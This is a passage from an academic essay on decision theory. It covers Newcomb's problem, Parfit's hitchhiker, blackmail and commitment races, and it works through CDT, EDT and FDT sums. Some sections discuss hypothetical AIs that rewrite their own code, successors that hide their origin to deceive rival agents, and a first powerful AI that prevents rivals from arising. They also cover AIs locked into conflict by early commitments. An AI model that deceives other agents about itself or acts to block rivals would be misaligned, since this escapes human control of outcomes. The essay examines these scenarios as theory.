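The EDT column assumes that one-boxing remains evidence about the box's contents until the agent looks inside. If the tickle defence works here too, one-boxing stops being evidence sooner, once she notices in herself the beliefs and desires that the predictor detected.

She would have to notice nearly all of it. The advantage of one-boxing for an EDT agent is:

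$1,000,000 × [P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box)] − $1,000

At the start, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.98. She will prefer to one-box until self-knowledge has reduced it to 0.001.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks whether deliberation would take her that far. In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, the agent leans towards whichever option currently looks better, and the gap shrinks as she becomes surer of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, she leans towards one-boxing. When the gap has narrowed to 0.001, the two options look equally good, and she gets stuck just short of certainty that she will one-box.

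Huttegger thinks the agent has stopped too soon. While any gap remains, she still has something to learn about herself, even if the options are tied. In Huttegger's model the gap therefore keeps closing, and the agent reverses direction and becomes certain that she will take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. Huttegger doesn't claim that this always reconciles the theories, because they can still conflict if the agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly.

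The model assumes, but can't show, that introspection would keep closing the gap. A predictor with a brain scanner may have found something that the agent can't detect however long she thinks. Carlsmith isn't sure how anyone could take account of everything that influences their own decision. He also likes EDT partly because it recommends one-boxing, so a version that recommends two-boxing would appeal to him much less.

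If Huttegger is right, an EDT agent may stop wanting the one-box bond before she sees any money. Signing is good news when she starts deliberating, but it stops being good news as she learns more about herself. Judged by her initial beliefs, she should sign quickly, before that happens. But Richard Jeffrey, who helped to develop the tickle defence, held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and by then she would rather have the extra $1,000.

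### Paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker

Leaving $1,000 in a box is odd, so philosophers often discuss late commitments using the more natural story of the hitchhiker in the desert, which goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the driver, who can spot lies with 99% accuracy, believed the hitchhiker's promise to pay $1,000 and drove her to the city. The question is whether she should pay now that they are at a cash machine and the driver can't make her.

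A CDT agent doesn't pay. Nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert, so paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. An EDT agent doesn't pay either. She already knows that she is safe, so paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer.

An FDT agent thinks that the driver's judgment in the desert depended on the decision she is making now. The driver was trying to work out what she would do at the cash machine, and was very likely to get it right. Counting death as a loss of $1,000,000, as before, she compares two policies:

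Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010, so she pays. CDT and EDT agents seldom face this decision because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the driver leaves most of them to die in the desert, 99 out of every 100.

The online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, if the agent cares enough about improving her chances of rescue. With a driver who is right 60% of the time, the policy of paying is still better by $199,400 in expectation.

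In this story, CDT and EDT agents lose interest in a commitment at almost the same time. The CDT agent loses interest when the driver has finished studying her face. The EDT agent loses interest a few seconds later, when the driver opens the passenger door or drives off and she learns her fate.

Many people would pay the driver, but they may be thinking of gratitude or of keeping their word. Carlsmith would happily pay too, but suggests a version without these distractions, in which the rescuer is a mean, unconscious machine that requires the agent to burn the money in the street and destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Someone who would pay the driver but wouldn't burn the money probably has moral reasons for paying, and her intuition is no evidence for FDT.

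The main argument against paying rests on a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what each of your options would get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most. The agent in the city is certain, and paying gets her less. One of Carlsmith's readers asked whether someone who had committed herself in the desert would also violate the principle, since if the commitment worked, she would have no decision to make in the city and would just go to the machine and pay. Carlsmith agreed, provided that she really had made the commitment and it literally removed the choice. He added that people don't usually think of commitments this way, since keeping a promise is still a choice.

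Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can recommend signing a contract in the desert and still think it a mistake to pay without one. Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the word "rational" applies to the payment itself, since everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays and that an agent should commit herself if she can. But an agent who reaches the city without a contract still has to decide whether to hand over $1,000, whatever word she uses for it.

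### Not knowing whether the cut-off has passed

So far the agent has known whether the predictor was finished with her. Suppose instead that somebody offers her the one-box device and she isn't sure whether the scan has happened yet. Let *q* be the probability that it is still to come. A CDT agent then faces the same sum as the successor program that didn't know when a predictor had scanned it:

Value of the device = $979,000 × q − $1,000 × (1 − q) = $980,000 × q − $1,000

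She should use it if *q*, the chance that the scan is still to come, is more than 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. A less accurate predictor raises the threshold only slightly, to 1 in 200 if it is right 60% of the time.

She might want to ask first whether the scan has happened, but the delay could make her miss it. If *q* is 50%, using the device immediately is worth $489,000 to her. Asking first would save her $1,000 in the half of cases where she is too late, so the answer is worth $500. If asking adds more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing the scan, she should use the device without asking.

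An economist's version of the puzzle produces almost the same threshold without a device. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, treats it as a game between an agent and a "superior being" who wants to predict correctly. The being puts either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque box, and then the agent makes her choice. She thinks there is a probability *p* that the being will be able to see what she chose and change the contents before she gets them. If it can, it will make the contents match her choice. Let *x* be the amount in the box at the moment:

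One-boxing: (1 − p) × x + p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − p) × x + $1,000

The first term is the same in both lines, so she should one-box if *p* is at least 0.001. This is ordinary causal reasoning, since her choice may help to cause what ends up in the box. The being knows how likely she thinks a late change is, so it can work out what she will do and fill the box correctly at the start. Its perfect record therefore follows from the game, whereas in the usual story it has to be assumed.

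Weber's threshold changes if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose she values money by its square root. If the box is currently empty, one-boxing means giving up a sure $1,000 for a small chance of a million, so she will do it only if *p* is at least 3.2%. If the box is currently full, two-boxing risks a million for an extra $1,000 that she hardly values, so she will one-box even if *p* is as low as 0.05%.

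A gambler causes the being more trouble. For some values of *p*, she would one-box if the box were empty and two-box if it were full, so neither filling the box nor leaving it empty is sure to match her choice. The being could keep its perfect record by threatening to leave the box empty whatever she does. But if she one-boxed anyway and it could still change the contents, it would want to put the money in, so she has no reason to believe the threat.

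A two-boxer will say that Weber is discussing a different problem. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has left and nobody will touch the boxes, so *p* is zero and Weber's agent also takes both. This is a fair reply about the puzzle as philosophers state it, but someone facing real boxes has only been told that nobody will touch them. If she has even a 1 in 1,000 doubt about that, CDT supports one-boxing.

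### The chance of being the simulation

In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave causal decision theorists another reason to take one box, namely that the agent might be inside the predictor's head. One of his readers preferred an explanation like Weber's, in which the predictor is a "wizard" who changes the contents after the choice.

Aaronson points out that the agent could base her choice on anything. She might remember a summer camp, a counsellor she disliked and some confiscated candy bars, count the letters in a few of those words, and take one box if the total is odd. To forecast this reliably, the predictor would need to know her well enough to forecast anything else about her. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation of her so detailed that it amounts to a copy. The copy also believes it is standing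 in front of two boxes, so the agent can't tell whether she is the copy or the original.

If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. If she is the original, the contents are already settled. Let *s* be the probability that she is the copy. Then for a CDT agent:

Advantage of one-boxing = $1,000,000 × s − $1,000 × (1 − s)

One-boxing has the higher expected value if *s*, the agent's probability of being the predictor's simulation, is more than 1 in 1,001. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calculates that one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing if she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent.

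The threshold is close to the one for uncertain timing because the agent is again unsure whether the cut-off has passed. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Robin Hanson argued that you are better off opening both boxes once you are at them, but that just before the predictor gets its last data about you, you are better off being someone who would open one. Aaronson replied that the problem is strange because it makes these two moments identical. If the predictor works by simulation, the copy's choice is the last data it gets, so a copy at the boxes can still commit in time.

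The argument works only if the simulation is faithful. If the copy could tell it was a copy, it could one-box to get the real box filled, and the original could then take both boxes and prove the predictor wrong.

The copy must also care about the original's money. When a reader questioned him, Aaronson said he was assuming that the goal is to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns. Carlsmith considers copies that care only about themselves. The predictor will switch the simulation off as soon as it has an answer, so the copy gets nothing whichever choice it makes. Only the original's interests then count, and two-boxing has the higher expected value by $500 if *s* is 50%. But at those odds, the agent should one-box if, as a copy, she would care more than a thousandth as much about the original's money as the original does.

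It is less clear that a predictor has to simulate anyone. Another of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered with his point about memories. But people with a million dollars at stake don't usually decide by counting letters, and a predictor might do well by studying their genes or other people like them. The same reader added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person had read it and agreed. A person who knew that the predictor worked this way would no longer have a reason to think she was a simulation, or to one-box because she might be one.

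Even a predictor that simulates people only some of the time can make one-boxing the better choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives an example in which the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it runs a simulation and follows the result, so it is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about the probability *s* that the agent is the simulated copy, as they do about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and must say how likely heads is. On one view, the 50% chance of tails is split equally between the copy and the original, so *s* is 1/4. On the other, the agent is equally likely to be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy, so *s* is 1/3. One-boxing is better by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,700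 on the second.

The paper then proves that, for a wide class of problems, CDT can approve the policy that looked best beforehand if the agent has suitable beliefs about who she might be. This result requires the predictor's response to vary smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each option. If the response can jump suddenly, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind would work.

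The argument also applies to transparent boxes if the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing the million. An agent who sees a million dollars may then be a copy looking at simulated money. A CDT agent who cares about the original has the same kind of reason as before to leave the $1,000. An EDT agent may have one too, because she hasn't yet learned what the real box holds. The argument is harder to apply to Parfit's hitchhiker, since a driver who reads faces isn't running a copy of the passenger.

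Aaronson's reasoning still differs from FDT. An agent who follows it thinks that she controls either the prediction or the real choice but doesn't know which, whereas an FDT agent thinks that the output of her decision procedure settles both. The difference matters when identical twins play a prisoner's dilemma. Twins who follow CDT still defect, even if neither is sure which twin she is, because each wants money only for herself. Carlsmith adds that he is persuaded to one-box by imagining many practice rounds with toy money, not by worries about being a simulation. In those rounds, the box is full every time he takes only that box and empty every time he takes both.

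### If she doesn't know which theory is right

Someone who can't decide between the theories has an easy choice before the cut-off. After it, but before she knows what the box holds, the one-box bond is a certain loss of $1,000 under CDT and an expected gain of $979,000 under EDT and FDT. Once she sees the million, the bond is a $1,000 loss under EDT too. So if she puts most of her trust in EDT, she should sign before she looks.

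A 1 in 980 chance that the scan is still to come is enough to justify using the device, but the same chance that EDT is right may not be, even though the sums are so unequal. The timing of the scan is a fact, and a CDT agent agrees that she will lose a lot of money if she guesses wrong about it. The $979,000 is a gain only under EDT, since CDT implies that nobody who refuses the bond after the cut-off misses anything. Carlsmith mentions an argument that people should give extra weight to theories on which their choices have more influence, even if they think those theories are probably wrong. A committed two-boxer could reply that a larger gain under a theory doesn't by itself justify giving that theory more weight.

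If she thinks there is more than a 1 in 980 chance that the scan is still to come, CDT also favours the one-box bond, and she can sign it without choosing between the theories. Few people who have just heard about a strange experiment could be 99.9% sure of its timetable. But if she knows that the predictor made its forecast before she was born, she is too late to influence it and has to decide which theory to trust.

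## Blackmail and bargaining between agents that predict each other

A blackmailer predicts people for profit, whereas Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and wants nothing from the agent. Under all three theories, an agent still benefits from binding itself before the blackmailer makes her prediction. But she may be able to bind herself too, and the two may then commit to demands that can't both be met.

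### Mechanical blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares later retold with smaller sums. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it. Once the program starts, she can't stop it herself. It stops only if the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. The agent then learns by letter that the program is running.

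CDT and EDT agents both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so blackmailing either of them is safe. If either agent could commit in advance to refusing, the blackmailer would leave her alone, so that commitment is worth up to $1,000 to her. An FDT agent refuses even without committing in advance. She expects a policy of paying to cost her $1,000 and a policy of refusing to cost nothing, because the blackmailer never starts the program against people who would refuse.

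The stakes are the reverse of those in Newcomb's problem. A bond to one-box gives up $1,000 for a very good chance of $1,000,000. A bond to refuse blackmail saves $1,000 but costs $1,000,000 if the blackmailer makes a mistake. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and assume that she always blackmails people who would pay:

Expected cost of refusing: $1,000,000 × e

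Expected cost of paying: $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares set *e* at 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent still refuses. If *e* were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (Their paper prints this second error rate as 0.011%, but they must mean 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.) CDT and EDT agents make the same calculation when offered the bond in advance, so the advice of all three theories changes at 0.1%.

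The blackmailer needs to be just as careful, because she also loses $1,000,000 if her victim refuses. Suppose she is 99% sure that the victim will pay, which would be good enough for Newcomb's predictor:

0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$9,010

The blackmailer shouldn't start the program unless she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. In the original version of the story, a researcher demands $100 million from a stock-trading AI and threatens it with a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The researcher needs to be only 60% sure of being paid. The AI does better with a policy of refusing unless more than two-thirds of the agents with that policy are blackmailed anyway, by mistake.

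An FDT agent who has a letter from a fallible blackmailer knows that the prediction was wrong, and she still gives up $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. Parfit discussed a similar case in 1984. Two people share an island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and everyone can see that he has changed. This frees him until the other man forgets the change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave ignores him and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat. CDT and EDT agents would agree. An FDT agent would say that the former slave's policy was good and he was unlucky.

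EDT agents are also open to a kind of blackmail that doesn't work on CDT agents. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's stories, a trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the AI perfectly, may send it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. The message explains all this. An EDT agent pays, because paying is proof that there is no scandal, although it does nothing to prevent one. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

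Policy of paying: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Policy of refusing: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay as soon as they get the message. An EDT agent would pay up to $99.6 million beforehand for a bond that commits it to refusing, if buying the bond is no evidence about the scandal. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if it knows itself perfectly.

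### When the blackmailer has the original code

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent wants the bond only if it can influence the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein show how a blackmailer could exploit this. In their "retro blackmail" problem, the researcher with the virus gets a copy of the AI's original code. The AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

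An AI that would use this chance to rewrite itself to refuse blackmail is safe, because the researcher can predict this from its old code. A CDT agent doesn't use the chance, because it reasons that nothing it does now can alter what the researcher learns from that code. If it is sure that the blackmail is coming anyway, it expects to lose $150 million with a rewrite and $100 million without one, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The son of CDT, the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into, has the same weakness, because it takes account of a prediction only if its own creation helped cause that prediction.

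### Whether a rival could exploit every successor

In 2018 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued online about how much this weakness matters. Cohen was more than 99% confident that things would go well if people built a superintelligent AI that followed CDT and had the right goals. He expected it to change itself to stop following CDT, but he trusted whatever it became. Yudkowsky thought CDT might be good enough for an AI with a narrow task and no freedom to rewrite itself. Otherwise, he said, an LDT agent could take nearly everything the CDT agent had.

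His example was the ultimatum game. One player proposes a way to split $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal and knows that its LDT opponent will reject any offer below $9.99. It offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, because a cent is better than nothing. The LDT agent can predict this, so it has a reason to be the kind of agent that rejects lower offers.

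Yudkowsky argued that the CDT agent wouldn't build a successor that never offers more than $5, because it expects the LDT agent to go on rejecting low offers from any successor. The LDT agent settled on this policy by simulating the CDT agent and finding that it would build a successor that gives in. The CDT agent doesn't think its choice of successor controls the result of that simulation, so it takes the demand for $9.99 as fixed. Given that demand, a stubborn successor would only lose the last cent. The CDT agent therefore builds one that gives in, as the LDT agent predicted, and that successor will do the same if it ever builds another.

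The argument requires the CDT agent to be almost certain that its opponent won't back down. Let *h* be the probability that the LDT agent will hold out against any successor, and suppose that it will otherwise accept $5 from a stubborn one:

Stubborn successor: $5 × (1 − h)

Successor that gives in: $0.01

A CDT agent builds the stubborn successor unless *h* is above 99.8%. If the opponent demanded only $9, the threshold would be 80%. So an extremely greedy demand works only on a victim who has almost no doubt about it. Two superintelligent programs that can read each other's code might have that little doubt, but most negotiators have more.

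Cohen asked why an AI that understood all this couldn't make itself unexploitable before any rival existed. Yudkowsky said that the rival would ignore the attempt. Whether he is right depends on what the rival studies. If the rival looks at the successor, building a stubborn successor early helps cause what the rival finds, so CDT recommends building one. The rival's best response is then to accept $5. If the rival works from the original code, as in retro blackmail, CDT doesn't give this reason to be stubborn. But if the rival simulates that code, the CDT agent may have a different reason. By Aaronson's argument, the agent might itself be the simulation, and then being stubborn could cause the rival to demand less.

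Yudkowsky also said that CDT agents would tend to build one particular algorithm, which is as easy to exploit as CDT. Cohen replied that this successor, the "son of CDT", "could be literally anything", since what a CDT agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. If LDT agents treat some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent will build that kind. If they treat no agent created after the first causal decision theorist fairly, it is already too late for everyone, because some humans are causal decision theorists. Cohen is right that the successor depends on the expected adversaries, but this doesn't protect it from a rival that treats agents differently according to who built them and why.

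He doubted that a rival could draw this distinction. Almost anything a CDT agent does affects which agents will exist later, so it is unclear which of them are its "sons". He asked whether an LDT agent would offer one cent to another LDT agent whose human designer had a causal decision theorist among his ancestors. This objection seems weaker, because the rival only needs to ask whether its demand would have affected what the builder built, and it can do that without defining "son". In his example, the designer's ancestor had never heard of the rival and wasn't giving in to anyone.

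To answer that question, however, the rival has to know how its opponent came to exist. Linda Linsefors, who joined the discussion, pointed out that a successor could hide its origin or pretend that it had always followed LDT. Suppose the rival can't tell successors that would give in from agents that never offer more than $5. Let *u* be the probability that it is facing one of the stubborn agents:

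Demanding $9.99: $9.99 × (1 − u)

Accepting $5: $5

The rival should accept $5 if *u* is above about 50%. Concealment is the best of the replies because it works by ordinary causation, so a CDT agent can see why it helps. It fails only if the rival can reconstruct the past. Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, had earlier suggested that a very powerful AI might infer the laws of physics and simulate the universe up to the moment when its opponent was built. Others objected that quantum events are random and that the AI wouldn't know where in the simulated universe to look.

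Finally, Cohen suggested that the first powerful AI would prevent any rival from arising, though he admitted that relying on this would concede much of the argument. His suggestion may give engineers a good reason not to worry about CDT, but it doesn't show that a CDT agent would do well against an LDT agent. The first AI also wouldn't stop rivals from arising on other planets, and those were the rivals that worried Dai.

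### The race to commit

In Yudkowsky's example, the LDT agent wins because the CDT agent treats the other side's policy as fixed and chooses the best response to it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what happens if each side wants the other to do that. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how they came to face their options. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, the one who commits first gets most of what is at stake.

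In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees her do it and still has his own. Commitment can give the same advantage when two agents have to divide $10. Each can either stay flexible or bind itself to demand $6. Two flexible agents split the money evenly, and a flexible agent who meets a bound one takes the remaining $4. If both bind themselves, they get nothing.

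| | Other agent binds | Other agent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binds | 0 each | Agent $6, other $4 |
| Agent stays flexible | Agent $4, other $6 | $5 each |

If an agent can bind itself where the other will see it in time, it gets $6. If they choose without seeing each other, let *b* be the probability that the other binds:

Binding: $6 × (1 − b)

Staying flexible: $4 × b + $5 × (1 − b) = $5 − $1 × b

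Binding is better if *b* is below 20%. If each agent is confident that the other will stay flexible, both bind and both get nothing. EDT and FDT agents can avoid this when they know they are facing an exact copy. They expect the copy to do whatever they do, so they stay flexible and get $5 each instead of nothing. With a stranger whose reasoning has no connection to their own, they make the same calculation as a CDT agent. All three theories then give the same advice, and two agents who follow it can still end up with nothing.

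Kokotajlo notes that "first" refers to what an agent knows when it commits, not to clock time. Learning about the other side's commitment puts an agent at a disadvantage, so it has reason to bind itself before it thinks much about the other side. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to commit before the predictor's cut-off, whereas in a commitment race each agent is also a predictor and wants to commit before what it learns about the other gives it reason to back down.

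An agent can resist a rival's commitment by refusing to observe it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see whether the other driver still has her steering wheel, so she gains nothing by throwing it away. But if she has already thrown it away, expecting him to be watching, she will crash into him.

Agents that commit early also know less when they commit. Dai sees this as a problem for updateless agents that let a small, early version of themselves choose the policy. If that version thinks for too long, it will work out what other agents have committed to and lose bargaining power. Dai worries that rival AI builders would each allow less thinking time than is sensible, so that their own AI commits before the others.

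Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards some of the other's reasonable demands as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war. He argues that even intelligent agents could make this mistake, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do it before they are wise enough to see the danger. People rarely make commitments they literally can't break, but an AI may be able to make one just by changing its code. He offers the scenario as a possibility rather than a forecast, and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

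### Proposed remedies

Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents get into commitment races, because a sensible agent doesn't let others profit from committing first. Suppose he and someone else are splitting $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair but the other person demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other person expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by asking for more. He would then get about $3.33 on average, instead of the $4 he would get by always accepting.

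The policy also limits the damage when two reasonable agents disagree about fairness. If each thinks it deserves $5.50 and one demands that much, the other agrees with a probability just below 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, so they lose the $10 only about 18% of the time. But the policy deters only agents that take account of it before they commit. An agent that bound itself to demand $6 because it expected everyone to give in won't reconsider. Another agent might also use Yudkowsky's method against him by rejecting his offers until he adopts its idea of a fair share. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and is less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution, even in theory. Yudkowsky says he was describing what a solution should look like and has no general method for finding one.

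Agents that meet repeatedly have a reason to be moderate. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two players who divide a prize in every round. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand. In a single round, nobody commits to less than the whole prize, because a mixed strategy does better, as the table shows. Against a flexible opponent, committing to $6 gets $6, but committing to all $10 with a probability of 60% and otherwise staying flexible gets an average of $8. Against an opponent committed to demanding $6, the mixed strategy still gets an average of $1.60, while committing to $6 gets nothing.

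The result changes if each division sets a precedent, so that two flexible players divide the prize as it was last divided. Pei proves that if players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to half the prize in almost every round. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The proof doesn't show that players would settle on one of these equilibria rather than a worse one, and it doesn't apply to agents who meet only once.

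An agent could also keep the right to revise a commitment that it made in ignorance. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered asks what it would have committed to if it had known. This would help an AI that had overlooked a second definition of fairness. But it is hard to decide which discoveries should permit a revision. If the agent may also revise its policy when it learns that a rival has made a commitment, it loses the advantage of having committed.

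A less ambitious approach is to leave the agents' demands alone and reduce the harm if they clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could hold a lottery for it, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

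*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies this to programs that can read each other's code. Two AI assistants, each acting for one person, have to agree on one of three times for a meeting. Each person gets 3 if the meeting is at their own favourite time and 1 if it is at the other person's. The third time is worth 1 to each, and both get nothing if the assistants don't agree. Reading code doesn't guarantee agreement. If each person expects the other's assistant to give way to a program that accepts only one time, both will submit programs that accept only their own favourite, and there will be no meeting.

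The remedy is for each program to keep its original strategy but add a check. If both programs have the check, they first work out what their original strategies would do. If the result is a clash and both checks specify the same better outcome, the programs switch to it. In the example, the two people meet at the third time and each gets 1, which is what either would have got by giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always have reason to accept a check that guarantees them at least this much. The proof assumes, among other things, that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate and that the programs can read each other's code exactly. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe improvements that rely instead on promises that others can verify afterwards.

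Making a clash less costly may encourage agents to risk one. Suppose two bound agents in the table got $4 each instead of nothing. Binding would then never be worse than staying flexible, so both might bind every time and get $4 each. Without this protection, agents who each bind 20% of the time average $4.80. A safe Pareto improvement helps agents whose demands stay the same, but it may not help if they respond by demanding more.

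According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely. Participants said that the basic ideas needed more clarification and that researchers should test AI models for clearly bad bargaining behaviour. The Center published a new research agenda in April.

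## General commitments and acting as one would have committed

An agent who first hears about Newcomb's boxes after the scan is too late to bind herself for that problem, but she may have bound herself years earlier for every problem of that kind. Some people recommend making such a general commitment now. A bolder proposal is the rule that she should act as she would have committed herself to act, even if she never made any commitment. She can follow this rule however late she hears about the problem, whereas a general commitment has to come before the prediction in order to affect it.

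### A commitment that covers every predictor

Suppose an agent binds herself at age twenty to one-box with any predictor that studies her from then on. At forty, she learns that a predictor scanned her last night and has already set up the boxes. Her commitment was in force during the scan, so it helped cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, even though she knew nothing about this predictor when she made the commitment.

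A twenty-year-old CDT agent would value the commitment at $979,000 times her chance of ever meeting such a predictor, or 98 cents if that chance is one in a million. The commitment is worth more if it also covers blackmailers, drivers in deserts and anyone else who might forecast her behaviour, but then she has to say exactly what it covers. One of Carlsmith's readers imagined a conversation in which Alice and Bob turn to mathematics at this point, because Alice isn't sure she can keep a commitment that she doesn't understand rigorously.

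Like the policy of the son of CDT, the commitment has a starting date. A CDT agent wouldn't extend it to predictors that finished studying her before she was twenty.

### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn thinks that a rational person needn't do anything special at twenty. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but that the usual excuse that predictors reward irrationality had come to sound "self-pitying". He argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without believing in backwards causation.

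Spohn's argument separates the decision from the act. In the toxin puzzle, the agent can decide before midnight to drink, and that decision causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking the next day. She should therefore make the decision with the best effects, which is to drink, because it brings her a fortune and only a few hours of sickness. Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same causal structure. If the agent decides before the prediction is made, her decision causes both the prediction and her later act. By ordinary causal reasoning, deciding to one-box is then worth $990,000 and deciding to two-box is worth $11,000. Spohn says the apparent need for an arrow back in time from the act to the prediction comes from leaving their common cause, the decision, out of the causal diagram.

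Spohn compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, a person shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, she may as well smoke. But if the desire causes the cancer, by some route other than smoking, she would do best not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is like the second story, but Spohn thinks it is like the third, with the decision in place of the desire.

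The obvious objection is that people start to think about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn answers that someone may start deliberating late and discover that she "was committed to one-box all along". Most people have never considered whether polar bears live in Africa, yet their minds are already made up. Similarly, a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing without ever thinking about it, and the predictor may have noticed how consistently rational she was. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

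The case for acting as one would have committed is weak because the agent can't choose to have been committed. If she was committed, she will take one box and probably find $1 million in it. If she reaches the boxes undecided, the early decision in Spohn's diagram never happened, so the diagram gives her no causal reason to leave the $1,000. Schwarz reads Spohn as advising everyone to bind themselves in advance in case they meet a predictor. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help someone already facing the boxes.

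Spohn also requires the early decision to be so firm that it rules out even the thought that one might reconsider, which makes it hard to distinguish from a binding device. Meacham treats binding and willpower as different, but he grants in a footnote that one could describe a person with an iron will as having the extra option of going straight to the result of her plan.

### Acting on a commitment that nobody made

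Meacham's own alternative, *cohesive decision theory*, doesn't require the agent to have decided anything early. Its rule is to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She imagines complete strategies, each of which says what to do in every decision problem she could ever face, and values each strategy by the beliefs and desires she started with:

Value(S) = Σ P₀(o : S) × U₀(o)

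Here S is a strategy, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. She finds the strategy that is best by those probabilities and utilities, then does what it prescribes for the problem she now faces. The colon in P₀(o : S) is the same placeholder as in Meacham's general formula for expected utility, so the theory has an evidential version and a causal one.

An agent who follows this rule still uses her evidence to determine which of the strategy's instructions to follow, but not to decide which strategy is best. Different evidence puts her in a different decision problem, for which the strategy may have a different instruction.

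Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends, they are assuming that his theory is wrong. If it means whatever his cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current beliefs. He thinks people should judge the theory by whether it gives the right advice.

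Some of its advice is bad, as Meacham acknowledges. His example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there is worth 10 to her if she stays sober and −100 if she drinks, an evening at home is worth 5, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would drink. Then:

Going to the bar: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78

Staying at home: 5

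The strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" is worth 10, and she would have committed to it if she could. According to cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go to the bar, where she will probably drink. Going would be a good idea if she had taken a drug that made alcohol repulsive, but she hasn't, and thinking that it would have been good to take it doesn't have the same effect.

This example has no predictor, so it shows in a simple form that a plan worth committing to may be bad to start without the commitment. A defender of the theory could restrict it to strategies the agent can carry out. Under the restricted theory, she should stay at home but should still leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, since anyone is able to do that.

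### Two changes to an ordinary theory

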